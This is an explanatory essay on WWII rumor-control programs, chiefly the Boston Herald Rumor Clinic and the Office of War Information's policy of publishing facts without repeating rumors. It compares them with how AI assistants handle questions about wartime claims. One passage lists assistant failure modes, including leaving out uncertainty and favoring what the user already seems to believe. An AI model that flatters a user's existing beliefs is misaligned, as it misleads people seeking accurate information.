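# What Wartime Rumor-Control Programs Suggest for AI Assistants During Conflicts

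## Rumors in wartime and the assistants now asked about them

During the Second World War, governments, newspapers and psychologists in Britain and the United States organized programs to collect rumors and limit their spread or harm. They called this work rumor control, but they disagreed about how to do it. Some newspapers printed rumors and refuted them. The American government's information office preferred to publish the facts without mentioning the rumor. British officials tried for a while to get people to talk less. Some of the people who read the collected rumors came to treat them mainly as a list of things the public wanted to know and had not heard.

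People now bring wartime rumors to AI assistants, which are chatbots built on language models that often search the web before answering. Someone sees a video of a burning ship, or hears from a cousin that a city has fallen, and asks the assistant whether it is true. The assistant can repeat the claim and deny it, give the facts without repeating the claim, decline to answer, or say that nobody knows yet. Wartime officials argued over similar options and left many written records.

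### The programs, 1940 to 1945

Britain had been at war for more than two years when the United States entered, and its programs came first.

- May 1940: Home Intelligence, the division of Britain's Ministry of Information that studied public morale, begins daily reports on what people are saying, rumors included.
- July 1940: The ministry launches the Silent Column, a campaign against rumor and gloomy talk, and drops it within weeks.
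- January 1942: A month after Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington are already writing memoranda on rumors. Karey, in *The Rumor Project*, quotes one dated January 17.
- March 1942: The *Boston Herald* prints its first "Rumor Clinic", a column that refutes rumors heard in the city. Smithsonian magazine, in *World War II 'Rumor Clinics' Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*, counts more than 40 newspapers and magazines in the United States and Canada that started clinics during the war.
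- June 13, 1942: President Roosevelt creates the Office of War Information (OWI), which carries on the federal rumor project.
- February 1943: Home Intelligence circulates an OWI paper on rumors inside the British government, with a note that it agrees almost completely with British experience.
- December 1944: Home Intelligence issues the last of its regular reports.
- 1945: The OWI closes with the end of the war.

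### What counts as a rumor

In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (1945, reprinted 1960), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied wartime rumors, proposed to define a rumor as a "proposition for belief" about some topical matter that circulates without secure standards of evidence. This definition depends on what evidence the teller can offer, so a rumor can be true, although in everyday speech the word usually means a false story. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine (2007) also writes in *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* that "falsity is not a defining characteristic of rumor."

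Unlike "rumor", the newer words "misinformation" and "disinformation" depend on falsity. Misinformation is false content, whether or not the person spreading it knows that. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. For example, a story went around the United States during the war that the Red Cross made wounded soldiers pay for blood transfusions. When a woman repeated it at the hairdresser's with nothing to back it up, it was a rumor, and because it was false, it was also misinformation. If an enemy agent had invented it to discourage blood donors, it would have been disinformation when the agent spread it, though the woman would still have been sincere.

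A claim can be called a rumor before anyone knows whether it is true. Calling it misinformation requires knowing that it is false, and calling it disinformation also requires knowing something about motive. Early in a battle, nobody may know either. In *Rumors Have Rules* (American Scientist, 2024), a University of Washington team describes running into this problem while tracking claims about American elections. The two labels kept proving cumbersome or wrong, and in 2022 the team went back to "rumor" because it allowed them to respond before anyone had settled the truth of a claim. They add that people who label a claim false lose credibility when it later turns out to be valid, or possibly valid, and they give the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory as an example.

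Allport and Postman concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct. In their experiments, they projected a picture, had someone describe about twenty of its details to a person who could not see it, and passed the description along a chain of six or seven people. After five or six retellings, about 70 percent of the details were gone, and the remaining details had shifted toward what the tellers expected. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the chains the razor ended up in the Black man's hand.

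That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The subjects could not question whoever told them the story, and Allport and Postman concede that in this one respect the laboratory may have made accuracy harder than it is in life. In the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani cites a 1947 study by Theodore Caplow of American troops in the South Pacific, where many reports grew more accurate as they spread. Soldiers could ask questions, and men in danger checked what they heard, dropped details that officers denied, and stopped listening to comrades who had been wrong before. So retelling can distort a rumor or correct it, depending largely on whether listeners have a way to check it.

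### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman compressed their explanation of why rumors spread into a formula:

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. They multiplied i by a because they thought that a rumor needs both importance and ambiguity. If either is zero, there should be no rumor, however large the other is.

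An example with invented numbers shows the effect of multiplying importance by ambiguity instead of adding them. A mother in Boston has a son on a troopship. The ship's safety matters to her at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after two weeks without news the ambiguity is 8, so the product is 72. When her son telephones from port, the ambiguity and the product both fall to 0, and she has no further use for stories about the ship. A sum would fall only from 17 to 9, which would predict that she goes on trading rumors about a ship she knows is safe. For a man down the street who has no interest in the ship, importance is 0, so the product is 0 even when the ambiguity is 8, and he has no reason to talk about it.

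As Shibutani notes, nobody has shown that the relationship has exactly this form. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from data on rumors. Importance is also hard to measure, and later psychologists objected that the formula leaves out anxiety, which seems to drive people to pass on stories they would otherwise doubt. The formula is better read as a claim about which two things to look at than as an equation to compute.

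A rumor-control office cannot make a war unimportant to soldiers' families, so it has to work on ambiguity. Allport and Postman describe several kinds. There may be no news, or there may be conflicting reports, none more credible than the rest. There may also be plenty of official news that people distrust, which is how Allport and Postman explain the rumors about Pearl Harbor. More news helps when there is none. It may do very little when people distrust official news, since a person who thinks the government is hiding its losses can read any new figure as part of the cover-up.

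### What people were saying

In early 1942 the British liner *Queen Mary*, then a troopship, made an unexpected call at Boston Harbor. The newspapers could not explain the visit, though people in Boston could see the ship. That February the *Herald* called together local leaders to talk about rumors, and Allport asked what they had heard about the ship. According to Smithsonian magazine, one had heard that the Army had filled it with Black soldiers and was sending them on a suicide mission, and another that there had been a mutiny on board. Another rumor was that the ship carried no Jewish soldiers because all of them had got out of overseas duty. One man had heard that the ship had sunk off Boston with great loss of life.

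All of these rumors were false and they disagreed with one another, but they all concerned a large, visible and unexplained ship. *Rumours in Wartime* (1943), the Office of War Information paper that Home Intelligence circulated in London, describes this predicament. When a warship lies in an American harbor, hundreds of people can see it, but the press cannot report it without helping the enemy. Extravagant stories may then spring up about the ship, its crew or its cargo. The paper calls the situation unavoidable but adds that the stories need not spread if people keep what they see to themselves. In the formula's terms, the government was deliberately keeping ambiguity high, for a decent reason.

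A bare report that the *Queen Mary* would sail the next morning with thousands of troops would also have been a rumor. It could easily have been true, and it would have worried the Navy more than the rumor about the mutiny.

Two large American collections indicate what else people repeated. Robert Knapp, a Harvard psychologist who helped edit the Boston column, sorted about 1,000 rumors from the summer of 1942 into three kinds: wedge-driving rumors, which express hostility to some group on one's own side; "bogey" rumors, which express fears; and "pipe-dream" rumors, which express wishes. Allport and Postman count 1,000 rumors in the collection, while Behavioral Scientist's *Loose Lips* (2020) gives 1,100. The OWI sorted 4,500 rumors, gathered over eleven months, into five classes, which it ranked roughly without publishing percentages.

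| Kind of rumor | Knapp, about 1,000 rumors | Office of War Information, 4,500 rumors |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to a group other than the enemy | Wedge-driving, 65.9% | Hate rumors, the greatest number |
| Fear of disaster or of enemy strength | Bogey, 25.4% | Anxiety rumors, the second group |
| Hope of an easy or early victory | Pipe-dream, 2.0% | Escape rumors, the third group |
| Prophecies and miracles | No separate class | Supernatural rumors, a few |
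| Amusing or novel tidbits | No separate class | Curiosity rumors, a substantial number |
| Unclassified | 6.7% | No such class |

The OWI's "hate rumor" and Knapp's "wedge-driving rumor" mean the same thing. The category covered more than the racial and religious bigotry that "hate rumor" suggests, though such bigotry was common. People said that Jews were evading the draft and that Black Americans were saving up ice picks for a revolt. The OWI's list of fifteen targets includes farmers, draft boards, rationing boards and the Army's administration, as well as Jews, Catholics and Black Americans.

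The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Anti-Jewish Rumors Occupy Third Place in the United States, Survey Establishes* reports a breakdown of rumors by target from the Massachusetts Committee on Public Safety, whose propaganda research division Knapp ran. The committee found that 21.3 percent of its rumors attacked the administration, 19.4 percent attacked the Army and Navy, 9.3 percent were anti-Semitic, 7.3 percent were anti-British and 3.1 percent were anti-Black. The survey appears to be Knapp's own collection counted another way, since its four categories of fear add up to 25.3 percent and its pipe dreams to 2.0 percent, close to his totals. If so, well over half of the hate rumors in the most-quoted sample were complaints about the government and the military. History News Network's *Fake News, Then and Now* describes the OWI's hate rumors as mostly bigotry against minorities, which may be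 true of the OWI's files but does not fit the Massachusetts figures.

The distinction matters because evidence affects the two kinds of complaint differently. "The Army wastes whole sides of beef" is hostile but may be true, at least at some camp. By contrast, Allport and Postman say that a story about Jewish draft evasion faded in the face of heavy Jewish enlistment, and that when shortages came, the same hostility returned as a story about Jews running the black market. The formula doesn't easily explain this, because the facts had removed the ambiguity about enlistment, and people who wanted someone to blame moved to a new subject.

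Many Americans blamed the enemy for the rumors. *Life* magazine speculated in October 1942 that the Axis was using shortwave broadcasts and saboteurs to exploit existing discontent. The OWI tested the claim about broadcasts by comparing rumors with themes in enemy propaganda since Pearl Harbor, and found a "relatively low relation" between them. Hardly any Americans listened to the broadcasts. The paper still says there can be "little doubt" that enemy agents were planting rumors, but it offers no count or case to support this. It better supports its finding that many hate rumors began at home, out of problems that the war had created or made worse.

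### How the collectors worked

None of these percentages can show how common a rumor was, because of how the rumors reached the people who counted them.

Knapp's rumors came from the Boston column and from readers of two national magazines, *Reader's Digest* and *The American Mercury*. People mailed rumors to the column and the editors selected from them, Knapp told The Harvard Crimson in *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*. For the OWI, field representatives of federal agencies enlisted dentists, beauty shop operators, policemen and librarians to write down what they heard, according to the Library of Congress's guide to the papers, *The World War II Rumor Project Collection* (1995). Karey quotes the office's advice that a taxi driver was a good choice because he could listen without having to join in. A lively, sociable person was a worse choice because he was too often the center of the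 conversation to remember it properly.

The reports gave a place and often a description of the speaker, but no name. According to the Library of Congress's *World War II's "Rumor Control" Project* (2021), a draft by the organizers warned against letting a community feel that "a Gestapo is being organized", and an editor underlined "Gestapo" and noted that a government document could not say that. High school and college teachers gathered a separate set of rumors and jokes from students. Some teachers removed items before turning in the collections, to show their students at their best.

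A collection like this can't show how common rumors were in conversation, because nobody recorded the conversations without them. A story heard by a million people and one heard by three could each enter the files as a single item. Collectors and readers also sent in what struck them as rumors, and a nasty story about the British probably struck people that way more readily than a hopeful guess that the war would end by Christmas. That could explain some of the gap between 65.9 percent and 2 percent, though we can't tell how much. Both collections also come almost entirely from 1942, when the war was going badly. Allport and Postman report that near the end of the war, the talk was almost all about when the fighting would stop.

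Unlike the rumor files, a poll has a denominator, so it can measure how common a belief is among the people asked. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students, a small and unusual population, whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent said they were. The rumor files do support ranking hostility first, since two offices with different methods both found more hostile rumors than any other kind.

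The missing denominator mattered less for the OWI's own purposes. Hall (2021), in *New Collection Online*, quotes a draft in which the organizers propose to study rumors "as a guide to information gaps". One person in Indiana asking why the government would not talk about the Aleutian Islands is enough to show that the question exists.

### How an assistant answers a question about today's war

People tend to ask an assistant about a claim when it matters to them and they cannot tell whether it is true. In a war, this is often before anyone has gathered reliable evidence. For example, a user might ask in the evening whether a certain warship sank that morning in a strait that two countries are fighting over.

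The assistant's language model learned from text that its developer collected up to a date called the training cutoff, so it has no information about this morning's events. If the assistant answers from the model alone, it can use only what the model learned about ships, straits and this war before the cutoff. It may describe an earlier sinking or rely on a ceasefire that has since collapsed, and the answer can read as smoothly as a correct one.

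Most assistants can therefore search the web, but they first have to recognize that a question needs a search. "Did the ship sink?" includes no date, so an assistant may take it for a question about history and not search.

When the model does search, it writes a query and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. In the first hours there may be no careful report to find. Navies still withhold news of losses for the same reasons as in 1942, and most of the pages that do exist may repeat the claim. The wording of the question makes this worse, because a query containing "warship sunk" tends to return pages with the same words. Some news publishers also block AI companies' software from reading their sites, so a good report can exist that the model can't read.

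Then the assistant has to choose which pages to rely on. Twelve articles may all be based on one anonymous post, and they will look like independent sources unless the assistant traces them back to it. The video may come from another war. A page may be undated or run by a government with a stake in the answer. A reporter can call the port to check, but a typical assistant has only what other people have already published.

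Last, the model composes the answer, one word or part of a word at a time, from the question, the pages it has retrieved and what it learned in training. At this step, it can turn "local media reported a sinking, which the navy denied" into "the ship sank". It may also confuse two ships, supply a casualty figure that no page contains, link to a page that doesn't match its claim, or favor what the user already seems to believe. The people in Allport and Postman's experiments lost most of the details of a story within a few retellings, and an assistant that condenses several articles into a paragraph must also leave out most of their details. The comparison is loose, because the model has the pages available and those people were working from memory. But the words that mark a report as uncertain are easy to drop, because they are short and the summary reads well without them.

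Errors from the early steps carry through to the end. If the search found only bad pages, the model can summarize them faithfully and still be wrong. Even if every step goes well, the model may only be able to report that the two navies disagree and no one else has been able to check. If the user then tells a friend that the ship has sunk, and neither of them opens the pages behind the answer, the claim is once again passing from person to person without secure evidence. That makes it a rumor by Allport and Postman's definition, whether or not it is true.

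## Printing rumors in order to refute them

Frances Sweeney, a journalist in her early thirties who edited the small muckraking *Boston City Reporter*, pushed hardest for a rumor clinic in Boston. She was an Irish-American Catholic, and the anti-Semitic, anti-British and defeatist stories circulating among the Boston Irish had long distressed her. According to Smithsonian magazine, she took her concerns in February 1942 to the *Boston Herald*, which called the meeting where local leaders compared what they had heard about the *Queen Mary*. The *Herald* printed its first "Rumor Clinic" on March 1.

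Gordon Allport, already a famous Harvard professor, and his student Robert Knapp provided the clinic's expertise in psychology. According to the New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II*, the clinic consisted of the newspaper, Knapp's Division of Propaganda Research at the Massachusetts Committee on Public Safety, and about 300 volunteers whom the division supervised. Some accounts call the volunteers rumor wardens and others morale wardens.

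### The founders' argument

Knapp compared a rumor to a torpedo, which keeps moving on its own once fired. By the time a story reached the clinic, people were already repeating it in bars and factories, so an editor could not stop it by keeping it out of the paper. He could only decide whether to print an answer for the people who had heard it. According to Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip*, the Boston experts thought that a false story left unanswered would "fester and spread like a poison", so the clinic should publish it with a reply.

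In March 1942 Knapp told The Harvard Crimson that disproving every rumor was obviously impossible, and that the column was meant more to make the public "rumor conscious". A reader who has seen a newspaper refute a dozen false stories should be slower to believe the next one, even if no column covers it.

In a paper reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Allport and Postman argue that rumors circulate because they explain and relieve people's emotional tensions. A family whose son has gone overseas looks for someone to blame, and a rumor about draft dodgers gives them a target. A bare denial takes that explanation away and leaves the family as unhappy as before. The clinic therefore wanted psychologists as well as reporters, because a psychologist could offer another explanation, based on the reader's own feelings. Knapp, for example, compared Americans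 who wanted to fight but had no way yet to do so to a man whose boss shouts at him and who then takes it out on his wife. He thought they were taking it out on the Jews, the British and the administration.

One objection is that a newspaper also reaches people who have never heard the rumor, and the OWI came to oppose the clinics for this reason. Later research partly supports both sides. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) cites a review of 22 studies in which rebuttal was the most frequent recommendation for reducing belief in a rumor, but he found in his own experiments that repeating a rumor can strengthen it, even next to a correction. The founders' argument is strongest for rumors that most readers already know, so the clinics' value depended heavily on which rumors the editors chose.

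### How a rumor got into the column

Official agencies supplied the rumors for the first column. By the following Sunday readers were sending in their own, and by the third week the clinic had more rumors than it could handle, according to a history of the clinics quoted in Mind Hacks' *The World War Two rumour labs* (2010). The clinic accepted only signed submissions, which presumably put off pranksters and let the staff follow up with questions.

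The wardens who listened for rumors included bartenders, waitresses, union representatives and insurance salesmen. In one Boston saloon, a man offered to buy a round because the Army had sent his son to Australia and promoted him to corporal. A stranger next to him said there was nothing to celebrate. He claimed that hundreds of soldiers had already come back from Australia insane because of the bad food and terrible living conditions, and that the hospitals had no room for them all. The bartender wrote the conversation down and sent it to the clinic.

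The editors then chose the stories that kept coming up. Most were about wasted rationed goods, government corruption, mistreatment of soldiers, imminent defeat or victory, and whether war bonds would be worth anything. Occasionally they chose a strange one, such as the story of a woman whose head exploded when she went to work in a shell factory after getting a permanent wave at a beauty parlor.

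The clinic kept anything that touched on military secrets out of the column. Knapp told the *Crimson* that the clinic had scores of tales about the whereabouts and use of the *Queen Mary* and had followed up none of them. The column therefore could not discuss the ship, even though its visit had filled the founding meeting with rumors. The same rule must have excluded many of the stories that worried soldiers' families most, about ships, losses and landings.

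To check a story the clinic could handle, a reporter or volunteer usually asked an expert or the agency concerned. Sometimes a warden traced the story back from one teller to another. *Life* magazine followed Sweeney as she did this with a rumor that Indian soldiers at Fort Devens, an Army post in Massachusetts, were raping and killing white people. She had heard it from William Harrison, a newspaper editor, who had heard it from a friend. The friend had heard it from an artist, Lawrence Kupferman, who had heard it from another artist, Giglio Dante. Dante had heard it in a North End bar from Tom McGowan, an agent of the seamen's union. McGowan said the rumor began when a soldier at the fort complained that Indians had no sense of humor.

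If McGowan was right, about five people turned a remark about humor into a story of rape and murder. But he is the only source for the last step, and he had a motive to make his own part sound innocent. Sweeney took what she had learned to the anti-Fascist editor of an Italian-language newspaper, who printed a refutation in a column like the *Herald*'s.

A council checked each *Herald* column before it appeared. According to Mental Floss' *How 'Rumor Clinics' Fought Fake News 80 Years Ago*, its members included the Boston police commissioner, the state's attorney general, and representatives of local unions and the chamber of commerce. These members disagreed about many things, and each could catch errors that the others might miss. But they also had positions to protect, which probably made it harder to print that a rumor about the police or the state government was true.

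After that, the column reached well beyond the *Herald*'s readers. High schools received copies, factories posted it on bulletin boards, department stores put it in pay envelopes, and laundries included it with customers' clean clothes.

### What an entry looked like

The layout hardly changed from week to week. Atlas Obscura reproduces an entry about Army canteens, which had this structure:

- *Rumor*, in italics: "Soldiers are being charged exorbitant prices in Army canteens" for cigarettes, beer and so on.
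- **FACT**, in bold: Army Public Relations replies "False!" It adds that the post exchanges, as the Army calls its shops, operate for the soldiers' benefit and sell at "GREATLY REDUCED RATES!"

Many entries had a third part, in which a psychologist explained why the story appealed to people. For the canteen story, the psychologist might have argued, much as Allport and Postman do elsewhere, that people who are short of food and comfort readily believe tales of waste and special privilege because such tales seem to explain the shortages.

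This is not a very good refutation. The rumor is that the Army overcharges, and the only source denying it is the Army's own publicity office. The entry also gives no prices. Comparing the price of a pack of cigarettes at the exchange and at the corner store would have been shorter, and any soldier on leave could have confirmed it to his parents. Time's *How to Combat Gossip* later recommended a quick response, a point-by-point refutation with solid evidence, and a trusted and neutral third party to deliver it. The canteen entry has no solid evidence and no neutral party, and a Sunday column could easily be a week late.

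Officials in Oregon did better with a rumor about criminals among 2,500 shipyard workers from the New York area. They investigated and reported that one man was on parole, and that he had not committed any heinous crime. Because they gave an exact number and admitted the small part of the rumor that was true, a reader who knew about the parolee would have had no reason to reject the rest. Their explanation of the rumor's origin was weaker. According to the Oregon Secretary of State's *We Are Being Invaded With Lies and Propaganda*, they blamed enemy propaganda meant to set the new workers against the old ones and the townspeople. The townspeople could just as easily have invented the story themselves when 2,500 strangers arrived.

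Another Oregon rumor told of a wife who gave her husband's golf clubs to a scrap metal drive by mistake, then found that Goodwill Industries had resold them. Goodwill denied getting anything from scrap drives. The officials explained that people who believed the story would stop giving scrap. They did not guess where the story came from, and their explanation holds up regardless of its origin.

### How the model spread

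Magazines spread the idea beyond Boston. *Reader's Digest* and *The American Mercury* published articles asking readers to mail their local rumors to Knapp and to help organize their own clinics. *Life* published its photo essay on Sweeney and the *Herald* in October 1942. Clinics followed in Philadelphia, San Francisco, Syracuse, Atlanta, Montreal and many smaller places, each with its own rules. Social scientists ran some, and women's groups, students and university clubs ran others. J. Edgar Hoover and Eleanor Roosevelt, who rarely agreed, both praised the work.

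Harvard students put their version on the radio. The Harvard Crimson's *College Rumors to Be Analyzed* (1942) announced on December 14 that a psychology instructor would discuss two subjects on the campus network that evening: whether students could travel over the vacation and when the military was likely to call up the various reserves. Any student of military age would have wanted to know about both that December, and neither had anything to do with enemy agents, although the announcement promised that the broadcast would strike at "fifth column chatter".

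*Psychology for the Fighting Man*, a 1943 book, also urged Army company commanders to start clinics on the Boston model and to teach their men to ask which latrine a story had come from. It recommended keeping troops too busy to gossip as a better remedy still, and suggested clinics for civilians because nobody could keep the whole public busy.

Accounts differ on how many clinics there were. Atlas Obscura reports at least a dozen operating at one time. Mental Floss, relying on a January 1943 *New York Times* feature, reports that as many as 40 newspapers ran a version of the column. Smithsonian's figure of more than 40 covers the whole war and includes magazines, and Behavioral Scientist counts more than 50 new clinics within a year of the first. The figures differ partly because they count different things. A newspaper that ran the column for two months belongs in a wartime total but perhaps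 not in a count of clinics open on a given day, and a count of newspapers would leave out a clinic run as a campus radio program. Some totals may also include clinics that people planned but never opened, since the OWI set requirements that few organizers could meet.

The clinics' end date is just as unclear. Behavioral Scientist says they were active until wartime rumors began to die down in 1943, but a newspaper in Reno, Nevada, was still printing a rumor clinic column in August 1944.

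### Whether the clinics worked

In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Allport and Postman admitted that it was hard to measure whether the clinics had reduced the spread of rumors. According to Smithsonian magazine, they did think the clinics had made people more "rumor conscious" and given the public some "rumor immunity". Knapp had named this as the aim five years earlier. Their conclusion was a judgment rather than a measurement, and Allport was one of the clinics' founders.

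Rumors became less common as the war went on, but this is poor evidence that the clinics worked. Allport and Postman themselves connect the decline to growing confidence in the news services. The war was also going better, so people had less to fear.

The best figures from the period on the effect of a denial concern President Roosevelt's radio speech of February 23, 1942, in which he denied the rumors about Pearl Harbor and restated the official losses. Three days earlier, 68 percent of the students in Allport and Postman's poll had thought the losses were greater than officially reported. On February 25, Allport and Postman put the same question to an equivalent group. About two thirds of the students who had neither heard nor read the speech still believed the rumors, but among those who knew the speech the figure was 24 points lower, at about 44 percent.

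The speech probably persuaded some students, unless those surveyed before and after it differed to begin with. If the students who knew the speech were simply the ones who already trusted Roosevelt, the rest should have been more suspicious than the group surveyed before it. Suppose that half of the students knew the speech and that it changed nobody's mind. For belief in the rumors to stay at 68 percent overall, with 44 percent among those who knew the speech, it would have to be 92 percent among the rest. It was about two thirds. The argument is weaker if only a few students knew the speech, and Allport and Postman do not give that number. They were most struck by the 44 percent who heard the president out and still did not believe him.

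*Wartime Rumors of Waste and Special Privilege* (1945) reports that regular readers of a newspaper's rumor clinic, a column that printed rumors to refute them, tended to believe rumors about rationing less than other people did. Floyd Allport and M. Lepkin asked people in Syracuse, New York, where the newspaper ran the clinic, whether they had heard various rumors and whether they believed them.

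That result favors the clinics, but readers chose to read the column. Regular readers may already have been skeptical of gossip or inclined to trust the government about rationing. They had also learned from the column that they were not supposed to believe rumors, and may have given a researcher the answer they thought was right. To separate these possibilities, Allport and Lepkin would have needed to assign the column at random and then compare belief in the two groups. They also found that people who had heard a rumor before were more likely to believe it, which is a concern because people can hear a rumor from a clinic column.

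Gordon Allport grew more cautious about what exposing prejudiced rumors could achieve. According to *Allport*, a textbook chapter from Bay Path University, he taught Boston's police captains about minority groups in 1944, the year after riots in Harlem and Detroit in which racial rumors had played an important part. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), he doubted that exposing a rumor "changes any deeply rooted prejudices". At most, he thought, it warns people with mild or negligible prejudice that such stories are bad for the country.

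His doubt is plausible, given how quickly the story about Jewish draft evasion turned into one about the black market, but it applies to only some of the rumors. In the Massachusetts survey, complaints about the administration and the armed forces were more than three times as common as anti-Semitic and anti-Black rumors combined. A man who had heard that the Red Cross charged soldiers for blood didn't necessarily hate anyone, and a clear answer might well have satisfied him. The clinics could probably do the most good with rumors like this one, about blood drives, war bonds, rationing and scrap, where the facts were not secret and the listener had no grudge.

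### An assistant that answers like the column

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that her cousin says soldiers in a current war have to buy their own body armor, and asks whether it is true. An answer on the Boston model would restate the claim and give a verdict, such as that the army issues armor to everyone it sends to the front but two units ran short in the spring. It would then cite the reports behind the verdict and explain why the story has spread, perhaps because photographs of soldiers with privately bought armor went around during the shortage.

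AI assistants usually repeat the claim, say whether it holds up, and link to some pages, but they tend not to explain why the rumor caught on unless the user asks. Sometimes that is wise. An assistant that tells a worried woman she believes her cousin out of frustration is guessing about a stranger, and she may reasonably take offense. It can instead describe the evidence that made the rumor believable, such as a real shortage, genuine photographs, and the army's three-week delay in commenting.

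Most answers are also not researched and reviewed as the column was. An ordinary assistant does not trace the story from the cousin back to whoever told it first, as Sweeney did, and no council reads the reply before the user does. Thousands of readers saw the *Herald*'s mistakes, and one who knew better might write in. A mistake about the body armor reaches only the user, who may not catch it because she didn't know the answer when she asked.

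An assistant is faster than a newspaper column, and it can answer the rumor a particular person has heard rather than one an editor picked from the mail. But that person gets answers only to the questions they think to ask. *Herald* readers saw new rumors refuted every Sunday, including some they had never doubted, and Knapp counted on that repeated practice to make them careful about rumors the column didn't cover.

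## Publishing the facts without repeating the rumor

In a 1943 *New York Times* feature, according to Atlas Obscura, the Office of War Information (OWI) charged that rumor clinics like the *Herald*'s were helping to spread the rumors they tried to stop. The OWI set out its alternative in *Rumours in Wartime*, which it wrote for newspaper editors, civic groups and ordinary citizens. Home Intelligence circulated the paper within the British government that February.

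### The argument

The Office of War Information (OWI), like Allport and Postman, assumed that rumors fill gaps in the news. "The antidote to most rumors is information," the OWI wrote, by which it meant clear, complete and honest news. It did not expect news to stop every rumor, because some situations are too complicated for the facts to reassure anyone and some people enjoy seeming to know a secret.

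Its second premise was that a denial may spread the rumor. An editor who denies that the Red Cross charges wounded soldiers for blood introduces the rumor to the many readers who had never heard it. He also can't keep up, because people invent rumors faster than he can check them.

The third premise was that publishing the facts can counter a rumor without repeating it. For example, a newspaper can describe how donated blood gets from the donor to the field hospital, and mention that the soldier pays nothing. The article teaches any reader something true about blood donation, and also answers the rumor for those who have heard it. The OWI called this blanketing, and concluded that editors should publish as much as they could about the subject of a rumor without mentioning the rumor itself.

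The strength of the second premise depends on how many readers already know the rumor. Suppose, hypothetically, that a newspaper has 400,000 readers, 20,000 of them have heard a rumor, and half of those believe it. A denial persuades half of the believers, so 5,000 people give up the rumor. If just 2 percent of the other 380,000 readers misremember the denial or decide the rumor must have some truth to it, 7,600 people start believing it, and the column does more harm than good. If half of the readers had already heard the rumor, the same denial would persuade 50,000 people to give it up and mislead 4,000. At these rates, the denial corrects as many people as it misleads when about 7 percent of readers already know the rumor.

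The OWI had no such figures, but an editor in 1943 didn't know what share of his readers had heard a given story either, which was a fair reason for caution. Later research supports part of the worry. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) reports that repetition makes even known falsehoods seem truer, but that corrections rarely make people believe the false claim more firmly.

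The OWI ended with five rules for citizens, which apply the same policy to conversation:

1. Never repeat a rumor.
2. Don't repeat one aloud even to deny it.
3. If you know facts that would deflate it, cite them promptly.
4. If you don't, ask the person telling it where he got his.
5. Don't give a rumor the benefit of any doubt.

The fourth rule is probably the most useful, because anyone can follow it without knowing anything about the subject. The fifth is hard to defend because it requires people to treat an unproved report as false, even though the OWI admitted that the government was withholding some facts. Under that rule, a Bostonian whose neighbor told him that the *Queen Mary* was in the harbor would have had to treat the report as false, although he could see the ship from the waterfront.

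### Seven dangers of fighting rumors

The OWI listed seven things that can go wrong when people fight rumors, and warned that even the best-intentioned groups could run into them. It gave no examples, but other wartime records contain some.

1. Rumor-fighters may circulate the rumors they deny. A story spread, mainly in the South, that Black maids and cooks were forming "Eleanor Clubs" and would walk off the job at Eleanor Roosevelt's urging. According to Smithsonian magazine, the attorney general had to repudiate it publicly, which could only have introduced the clubs to some people elsewhere. A modern simulation, *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021), found that sharing more corrections on Twitter could raise the very sales that the corrections were supposed to calm.

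2. They may circulate more rumors than they effectively deny. People in Oregon heard that the camp at Tule Lake, where the government was confining Japanese Americans, got first-grade ham that nobody else could buy. State rumor officials could not give a precise answer, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Enormous Lies Founded on Half-truths*. Had they printed this rumor anyway, readers would have got the grievance without a reply.

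3. They may make a community too "rumor-conscious", although this was the very thing Knapp hoped to do. Oregon's officials taught people to spot a rumor by whether it cast suspicion on allies, discredited the government, stirred up hatred or hurt morale. Truth was not on the list, so a citizen who learned the lesson well would have been suspicious of almost any complaint about the government.

4. They may create uneasiness, which breeds more rumors. A Portland mother passed on a story that nursery schools drugged children to keep them quiet. Her four-year-old had overheard her, and cried that he did not want to be "shot in the arm". The state health board found nothing to support the story, but it admitted to letting seven unlicensed day nurseries stay open because the others were full. An honest refutation would have given parents something new to worry about.

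5. They may exaggerate the danger of enemy propaganda. A wartime notice in a Utah newspaper, *Rumors Are Easy to Start*, described rumors as one of the Axis agents' best forms of sabotage. It then guessed that someone with too much old soap to sell had started the latest one.

6. They may deny only certain kinds of rumor, which leaves the others freer to spread. The *Herald* refuted stories about canteens but printed nothing about the *Queen Mary*, and a regular reader could have taken its silence for confirmation. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, describe a similar effect within a single statement: when a correction covers only part of it, people may infer that the rest is accurate.

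7. One group may take over the work and deny only the rumors that offend it. The Portland attorney who directed Oregon's rumor office had been national chairman of the German Boycott League, and the state valued his knowledge of German propaganda. His office duly found enemy propaganda in gossip about ex-convicts at the shipyards. A union official or a landlady might have noticed other rumors and explained this one differently.

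An office that uses blanketing publishes facts without naming the rumor, but it still has to choose which rumors to answer. Outsiders will find it harder to see which ones it ignored, because it never names the ones it answers.

### Hate rumors and the long list

The OWI considered hate rumors the most dangerous kind and the hardest to answer. It wrote that factual denials "appear to have had little effect" on them, and that when one was exposed, another expressing the same hatred took its place. It said this was because the hatred in such a rumor matters more than the false information. That would explain why the story about the black market could so easily replace the one about Jews and the draft.

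A denial can be correct without addressing the hostility behind a rumor. People near Portland, Oregon, heard that Black families were going to move into new defense housing and that local property owners were angry about it. Officials checked with the housing authority and learned that none of its 600 applications came from African Americans. That answered the factual claim, but it also implied that the owners would have had reason to complain if a few Black families had applied.

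The OWI also thought that denying a hate rumor kept the target in the public's mind and invited people to argue about it. It therefore told editors to print such a rumor only in a long list of similar charges against other groups. In the OWI's sample list, the British, big business, labor, farmers, Catholics, Jews, Baptists and Stalin are all "getting rich on the war".

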